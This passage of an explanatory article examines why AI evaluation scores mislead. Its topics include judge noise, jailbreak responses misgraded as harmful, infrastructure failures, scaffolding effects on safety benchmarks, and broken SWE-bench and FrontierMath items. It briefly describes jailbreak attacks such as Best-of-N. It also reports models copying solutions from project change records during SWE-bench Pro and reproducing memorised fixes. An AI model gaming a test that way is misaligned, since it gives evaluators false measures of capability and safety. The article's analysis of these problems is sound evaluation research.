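Next they reworded the policy, for example by moving an exception out of a rule and into a separate section at the top. Three annotators had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. The judge then graded the same records under the new wording, and the researchers counted the changed verdicts and subtracted the baseline:

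excess = share of verdicts changed after rewording − jitter

| Judge | Changed after rewording | Jitter | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Rewording caused nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's changes but only a minority of GPT-5.4-mini's. If we did not subtract the changes that would have happened anyway, GPT-5.4-mini would seem almost twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5.

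Weng and colleagues set 5% in advance as the threshold for an excess that matters in practice, and only Gemini 3 Flash exceeded it overall. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for most judges, with an excess of 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash also returned many verdicts that the software could not read, and counting these verdicts as changes would raise its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

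A judge that ignored the policy would also have no excess. To rule this out, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were responding to the policy's content.

The good result for GPT-5.4-mini is fragile. Its excess on clear-cut cases was 2.7% (interval 0.2% to 5.3%), and under a second policy with a different structure it had the largest excess of any judge.

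Subtracting the jitter can also hide a real effect. Suppose the judge marks a record unsafe with probability q under the original policy and q′ under the reworded one. Two independent verdicts, one under each policy, differ with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q), and the jitter is 2q(1 − q). The excess is therefore

(q′ − q)(1 − 2q)

If q is 0.5, the excess is zero whatever the rewording does, even if it makes the judge mark the record unsafe every time. If q is 0.2 and the rewording reduces it to zero, the excess is negative. Evaluators should therefore also report the change in the overall unsafe rate, which would show both changes.

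### Responses altered by an attack

Safety tests often include jailbreaks, attacks that alter a prompt to get past a model's refusals. Jailbreaks can also make the responses strange, and the makers of an automatic judge may not have included such text when they checked the judge against human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on such responses, using five attack methods on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. An automatic judge screened the output, and people rated 6,642 of the responses it flagged as harmful.

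By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these responses harmful, or 22% (the text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). The researchers then put together a set of responses that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, four widely used judges did only slightly better. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45% of one model's responses to unaltered requests and on 58% of another's. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful did not solve the problem.

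This does not mean that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use, because the researchers gave people only responses that the screening judge had already flagged. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to mark correctly. The researchers also could not count the harmful responses that the screening judge missed, so their correction can only lower an attack's success rate.

When the judge wrongly flags harmless responses, it particularly inflates the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. Suppose the model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so the evaluators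 would report that the attack almost always works.

Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In their main illustration, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least successful. The correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to have produced a truly harmful one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

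### Memory limits and failed requests

When a test requires a model to write and run programs, the computer is part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended level to no limit.

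Under the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the system shut a task down after a brief spike in memory use. Tripling the limit reduced these errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score (p = 0.40), since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced the errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. The model could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. The score was 6 points higher without a limit than under the strict one.

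The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic also says that time limits can affect scores, and it observed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly. It gives no figures for either effect. In tests of dangerous abilities, a tight limit could keep the score low and make the model look safer than it is.

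The company that hosts a model can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions mentioned earlier. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one of these models, GLM-4.6, had an accuracy of around 80% when hosted by Together and Fireworks but below 40% when hosted by Mancer and AtlasCloud.

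The model scored lower at the weaker hosts because requests failed, not because it knew less. Epoch AI found that some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and that others, including Mancer and AtlasCloud, returned empty or truncated responses. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score 40% if half of its answers never arrived. Epoch normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score, but counted them here to show what can go wrong.

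A fault that produces empty responses can make a model look safer in a safety test, because an empty response contains nothing harmful. A filter added by the host can have a similar effect. The script that regraded responses in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* recorded failed calls to the judge as "safe", and the researchers did not save the number of failures.

Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts, changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Other choices mattered less. With different prompts and temperatures, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, but the differences were not statistically significant because the test has only 198 questions. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely matched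 its independent runs.

### A three-point lead

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

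With the R2E-Gym scaffold and the usual temperature settings, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average and Devstral-2 solved 34.9%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. An evaluator who ran each model once could get 36% for DeepSWE-preview and 33% for Devstral-2, both within the range the researchers observed. The evaluator would then report a 3-point lead for DeepSWE-preview, even though its average was 0.5 points lower.

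The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

A 3-point lead is therefore 1.4 standard deviations. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in six. Over ten runs of each model, Devstral-2 is ahead by 0.5 points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 1.9, so the data do not show which model is better on these tasks.

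If the true difference were 3 points, four runs of each model would detect it about 80% of the time. A claim about similar tasks in general would need a wider margin.

With the temperature set to zero, the run-to-run variation stayed about as large or increased, and DeepSWE-preview's average with R2E-Gym fell from 34.4% to 19.2%.

Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and matched. This rule is reasonable for coding tests, but the noise floor varies too much between tests for one threshold to suit them all.

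### Why more test items do not help

A larger test does not remove an error shared by every mark, such as a judge's bias. In the terms of the previous section, all the responses graded by one judge under one prompt belong to a single cluster. If σ is the standard deviation of the shared error and n is the number of independent items, the standard error of a rate p is about

√(σ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Zhang's results for DeepSeek V3 give an idea of the size of the two terms. Its harmful-response rate averaged 26% over the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points between prompts. The sampling error for 400 requests is 2.2 points, which makes the total 9.1. With 40,000 requests, the sampling error would fall to 0.2 points and the total only to 8.8. (The 12 prompts are not a random sample of possible prompts, so this is just an illustration.)

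A host that cuts off long responses will do so however long the test is. Evaluators can find the fault by reading the logs or trying a second host, but not by rerunning the test on the same host.

A medical study shows that a narrow interval can be misleading. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to list the missing evidence and to avoid a definite diagnosis if there is too little information. Four models answered 1,200 paired cases with and without the prompt. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the prompt reduced the share of unsafe, overconfident answers by 24.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 21.8 to 27.7. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers and found a reduction of 13.1 points, far outside that interval.

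The benefit was probably real, though its size is in doubt. Both judges' scores showed an improvement. When Afrasyab kept the prompt's section headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the unsafe rate rose to about 80%, so GPT-5.4-nano was not simply giving better scores for the format.

Adding more judges may not correct grading errors, because judges can share them. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Human labels are a better check, but they have to cover the responses in question. In Afrasyab's study, clinicians reviewed a sample of the answers and found that the judge GPT-5.4-nano had flagged every unsafe one, along with 45% of the safe ones. Those rates cannot hold for the whole test, because a judge with those rates would flag at least 45% of any set of answers, and GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7%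 of those given with the new prompt. To correct the measured improvement, clinicians would need to label random samples of the answers given with and without that prompt.

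## A safety drop traced to the question format

Many products put a scaffold between the user and the model. The scaffold may split a request into parts, run the model on each, and combine the results. Developers mostly report standard safety benchmarks without a scaffold, so the scores may not apply to such products. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether they do.

Gringras explains in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* that the idea came from a joint exercise by three government institutes, from the US, the UK and Singapore. The institutes ran the same maths benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted the answers and to limits on output length.

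The study tested six models: Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each answered 2,617 items from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Some passages do not contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people believe a false answer. The sycophancy test asks for an opinion after the user has stated one, and a response counts as safe if the model does not simply agree. These three benchmarks are multiple-choice. The fourth combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look harmful.

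The models answered every item directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, one call to the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

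Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data. Exclusions left 60,112 of the 62,808 responses. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

Map-reduce lowered the pooled share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. The interval accounts for clustering because it comes from resampling whole items with all their responses. The drop remained significant in 18 versions of the analysis that left out a benchmark or a model or handled unreadable answers differently. An evaluator could easily have stopped there and concluded that splitting up tasks makes models less safe.

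### The missing answer options

The table shows how much each scaffold changed the share of safe responses, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Safe when called directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

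The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, where Gringras had predicted no effect. To find out why, Gringras logged the prompts the scaffolds sent to the models. In 150 map-reduce runs, only 8 of 423 worker prompts contained any trace of answer options, although about half of the original questions had them. The final call still received the full question.

Suppose a question lists five statements about sugar and children and asks which is true. A worker that receives only the topic may write a paragraph repeating the popular belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. The final call then has to select a statement with that paragraph in its context.

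Gringras tested this explanation by adding the answer options to every worker prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way. The table gives the number of safe responses out of 200 for each model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
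| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% [75, 103] |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% [48, 82] |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% [35, 90] |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% [4, 67] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% (interval unstable) |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe responses, or about 60%. The rest of the loss could come from the splitting or from the wording of the scaffold's prompts. The 60% figure doesn't apply to the pooled drop of 7.3 points, because that drop includes two benchmarks that this test left out.

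Two smaller experiments support the same explanation. Asking the models to reason at length while keeping the answer options changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone does not cause the drop. LangChain, a commonly used toolkit for building such software, has a version of map-reduce that also gives the workers the original question. With this version, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 4 points on 50 BBQ items, compared with 28 points on the same items with the study's own version.

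A company that runs multiple-choice questions through this kind of scaffold would still get the worse answers. But users rarely type their questions with lettered options, so the drop is weak evidence of how a map-reduce product would respond to them.

### The same items in two formats

The missing options raised the wider question of how far safety scores depend on the multiple-choice format. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Two of the tests, MMLU (a general knowledge test) and a set of factual questions about AI, were controls that do not measure safety.

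| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can also change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in the multiple-choice test (57.1% versus 42.1%), but less often in the open-ended test (60.0% versus 75.0%).

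These results do not explain the map-reduce drop, because removing the options raised safety scores here but lowered them under map-reduce. In the open-ended test, the model's own answer is scored, whereas the final call in map-reduce still has to pick a lettered option, using notes from workers that never received the options.

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which gives the figures from the paper's first version, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". One reason was that map-reduce made almost no difference in the format experiment when the format stayed the same. But every worker received the whole question, so the experiment could not have detected harm from splitting questions. The revised paper acknowledges this limit and relies instead on the test with restored options.

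The revision also cut the BBQ difference from 16.2 points to 4.8. The multiple-choice score for the 28 questions with a clear answer stayed at 91.1%, so the correction must have come from the 32 questions whose passages do not contain the answer. For those, the share of multiple-choice answers marked safe would have to rise from about 76% to 97%. The original claim that changing the format nearly eliminated the models' bias was therefore mostly due to a scoring error, though a smaller difference remains.

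Some of the remaining differences may also come from scoring. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open-ended ones. The control scores are only weak evidence against a lenient judge. General leniency should have raised them, and they did not rise, but the control on facts about AI had only ten questions, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Three of the 50 MMLU questions referred to options that the open-ended version did not include, and dropping them reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the models were called directly. A judge could also be lenient about sycophancy and strict about facts.

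An LLM-run audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient marks, but no person has regraded the answers without knowing the original marks. Until someone does, the gap of 5 to 20 points is best read as a difference between two testing procedures. We don't know how much of it reflects a change in what the models are willing to say.

### Opposite effects in one average

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point, but two of the five models changed a lot in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of its direct answers and 32.2% of its map-reduce answers, a loss of 16.8 points that a developer using the model would not see in the average. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. The other three models changed by between −4.2 and +3.3 points.

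Llama 4's gain may be partly due to its low starting score of 11%, because almost any disturbance to its answers is more likely to raise a score that low than to lower it.

The content of the sub-questions may explain Opus 4.6's result. Its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinion for 50.4% of the items, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of the cases with such details and 46.0% of those without. So a model that includes more of the user's views in its sub-questions may agree with the user more. But the two groups contain different questions, and the user's politics may be harder to leave out of questions where agreement is more likely. Gringras had not planned this analysis in advance and treats it as exploratory.

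Averages within a single benchmark can mislead in the same way. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points because the critic made the models overcautious, which is scored as unsafe on BBQ, rather than more biased. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions whose passages do not contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passages do. In a follow-up test that varied only the instructions, telling the models to search aggressively for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers to this second group of questions from 9.4% to 31.6%.

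XSTest and OR-Bench have a similar problem. Three-quarters of the requests are harmless, so a model that never refused anything would score 75%, about the same as the six models' direct average of 74.5%. Map-reduce raised the average partly by making some models refuse less. GPT-5.2 improved, wrongly refusing 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4 got worse at refusing harmful requests, dropping from 94.4% to 83.2%.

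### No significant difference and no meaningful difference

The other two scaffolds had small pooled effects, and Gringras wanted to show that they were small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because a large effect can also fail to reach significance if the sample is too small. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 10% of 200 prompts given directly and 12% of 200 other prompts given through a scaffold. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the scaffold could still be making the model much worse.

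An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. The evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise that large. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. A small, noisy study will usually fail because its interval is too wide.

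Gringras set the margin in advance at 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. ReAct lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.2. This effect is statistically significant, but it counts as equivalent to no effect because the whole interval falls within the margin. The multi-agent scaffold also lowered the score by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.5.

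Under a 2-point margin, a fall in a model's safe rate from 98% to 96% counts the same as a fall from 70% to 68%, even though the first doubles its unsafe responses and the second increases them by only a fifteenth.

Gringras also repeated the equivalence analysis for each benchmark separately, and only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed. The multi-agent scaffold passed only on XSTest and OR-Bench. Its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA had largely cancelled out in the pooled figure.

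### Wrong items and keyword searches

Early in the data collection, the sycophancy test used the wrong kind of question. The questions came from a "self-awareness" category in a model-written set published by Anthropic, and one example was whether the model has a self-attention mechanism. Answering these correctly takes factual knowledge, and there is no user to flatter. Gringras replaced them with 500 opinion questions and used factual questions like these as a control.

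Map-reduce raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the factual items from 49.2% to 60.0%. Under the old, incorrect label, this would have looked like a 10.8-point gain in resistance to sycophancy, but resistance measured on the opinion questions fell by 16.8 points.

Another problem was the scoring of refusals. An earlier version of the paper used a common shortcut, searching each response for words typical of a refusal, although the registered plan called for an LLM judge. When a refusal was long and included reasons, the keyword search often counted it as partial compliance.

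Gringras compared keyword search with the judge on five exploratory findings and concluded that keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, the keyword search flagged 39.3% of the sampled sub-questions as leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. With the judge, an apparent 14.2-point weakening of DeepSeek V3.2's responses to borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the other direction. The fifth finding, that models refused fewer harmless requests under map-reduce, barely changed.

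A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on 94.7% of the responses in the comparison, but both judges could have made the same errors.

An even simpler fault inflated the gap between two commercial scaffolds on the factual items from 15 points to 48. The program that extracted the answers looked for a single capital letter, and in longer responses it took the word "I" as the choice of option I. Gringras found the error by reading the responses. Repeating the analysis with different statistical choices did not reveal it, because every version used the same extracted answers.

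### Can the four scores be combined?

A developer might want to average the four benchmarks into one safety score and use it to compare models. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how reliable such a ranking would be. Part of the difference between two models' averages would persist if the evaluators had picked other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. The rest is due to the particular selection. G is the persistent part as a share of the total variance:

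G = V_model/(V_model + V_selection)

A G of 1 means that any similar set of tests would rank the models the same way, and 0 means that the ranking depends entirely on which tests were selected. G is also roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages on this set of tests and on another set like it.

The estimate for the five models with complete results is 0.251. The persistent differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the scatter due to the selection has one of about 4.5. Squaring these gives variances of about 6.8 and 20.3, and 6.8/(6.8 + 20.3) is about 0.25. Most of the scatter arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimate to only 0.51.

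With just five models, however, the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be worthless or quite reliable, and the data give no good reason to trust it. The project's website still has the first version's figure of 0.00 and the claim that the rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". That claim was too strong even for the first version, whose interval reached 0.752.

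### Limits of the study

Gringras, the only author, built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so small choices about prompts or the handling of answers may have suited that model. Without Opus 4.6, the map-reduce drop shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clearly significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The main result therefore does not depend on Opus 4.6's own scores, but finding out how the other five models would have scored with software built another way would take a replication using a different model. The code is public, so others could check or rebuild it.

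The scaffolds were simple, without web search or long-term memory, and the models were those available in February 2026. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or behaves deceptively often use open-ended tasks already, so the size of the format effect found here may not apply to them.

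## Benchmarks with broken questions: SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Gringras had to replace a whole category of questions because it measured the wrong thing. Many faults are harder to spot because they affect individual questions, such as a maths problem whose answer key is wrong. Finding them takes an item audit, in which people or programs check the questions one by one.

These faults can also affect decisions about risk. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, says that accurate measurement is important for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework. This policy sets out which abilities could lead to severe harm and what safeguards they call for. OpenAI also warns that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy.

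### How hidden tests score a fix

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers had already resolved each issue with a pull request, a proposed set of code changes.

Evaluators give the model the report and the code as it was before the fix. The model changes the code, and software then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has solved the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

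Grading fixes with tests works well if the tests accept any correct fix, but programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagrams to show the types of variables. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, though the user's report never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error.

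In another example, the original pull request fixed three faults in one function of SymPy, a maths library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described fault will fail.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, progress on this set had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

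The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining seven had various faults.

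OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed, which are more likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share may be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. The tests for those 362 evidently accept some correct fixes, because o3 passed them consistently, but they might also accept incomplete ones.

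If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so flawed problems could account for most of its failures. This share grows as models improve, and if scores level off for this reason, readers could easily mistake the plateau for a limit on what models can do.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called edit_only that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This suggests contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test items, their solutions or closely related material.

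OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could give the changed line of code and its position in the file from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second judge to check for this in the strongest cases. The examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but they don't show how much exposure raised any model's score.

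OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI still lists the older benchmark but labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, including 731 in its public part. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

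An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

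The defects fell mainly into four types:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the prompt doesn't specify | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out requirements that a model could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
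| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the task, so incomplete fixes pass | Too high |

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The largest disagreement was about low-coverage tests, which make tasks too easy to pass. The engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without these tasks, the engineers' total is 24.7% and the agents' is 23.3%, so the two reviews found almost the same share of unfairly hard tasks, though not necessarily the same tasks.

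Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both totals may be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, with 15% to 24% of the tasks judged unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests. One person did the audit, but the top of the range is close to OpenAI's figures for unfairly hard tasks.

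### A score above the ceiling

If 30% of tasks reject every correct answer, no honest solver can score above 70%. Yet the top score was 80.3%. To see how that is possible, let b be the share of broken tasks, s the model's pass rate on sound tasks, and g its pass rate on broken ones:

score = (1 − b)s + bg

The 70% ceiling assumes that g is zero, but the top score of 80.3%, or 587 passes out of 731 tasks, shows that it wasn't. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56.

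Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 36 passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents' count, came from tasks that should have been unfairly hard.

The model may have known or found the solutions to some of these. In February, OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. A model can also look up a solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. When the software company Cursor sealed those records and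 restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a company blog. Losing access to legitimate documentation could also explain some of that drop.

Other tasks may be broken but still possible to pass. An overly strict test rejects many correct fixes but accepts one that happens to match the original fix. For example, a model might choose the required function name because that name follows the project's usual style.

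The overall score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to determine how good the model is at sound tasks. With b at 30%, a model could score 80.3% by passing every sound task and 34% of the broken ones, or by passing every broken task and only 72% of the sound ones. Evaluators could find out which case is closer to the truth by scoring the sound tasks separately.

### FrontierMath version 2

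FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems, written by mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours to solve. Its hardest section is Tier 4. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

If the answer key for a FrontierMath problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. A model could still get credit by giving the same wrong answer, but this should be rare. Errors in FrontierMath therefore mostly lower scores, whereas errors in SWE-bench can raise or lower them.

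In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. It had originally estimated that 7% of the benchmark's problems were erroneous, a figure it cited in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. That article put a cap of about 70% on the share of problems that the models of the time could solve between them over repeated attempts. The broken problems may account for part of that apparent limit.

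Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records smaller, earlier corrections that also changed scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed the grader for one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another, and GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both. Epoch AI scores models on the 48 problems it keeps private, so two extra correct answers add 4.2 percentage points. Epoch AI also found a misworded public problem that several models had been answering correctly as written.

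Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's summary that the June correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The correction could raise a model's score a lot without the model being any better at maths. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, which is 18 of the 48 private problems. The new version has 41 private problems. If none of those 18 were among the flawed problems, removing the seven worst would raise the score to 44%. If the model could also solve all 12 corrected problems, it would score 73%.

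### When contamination changes the ranking

Contamination raises scores, but it only changes a ranking if some models benefit more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested how often this happens. It used the recorded answers of 47 public models to questions from four older benchmarks, in both the original wording and a paraphrase. A model that has memorized a question should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

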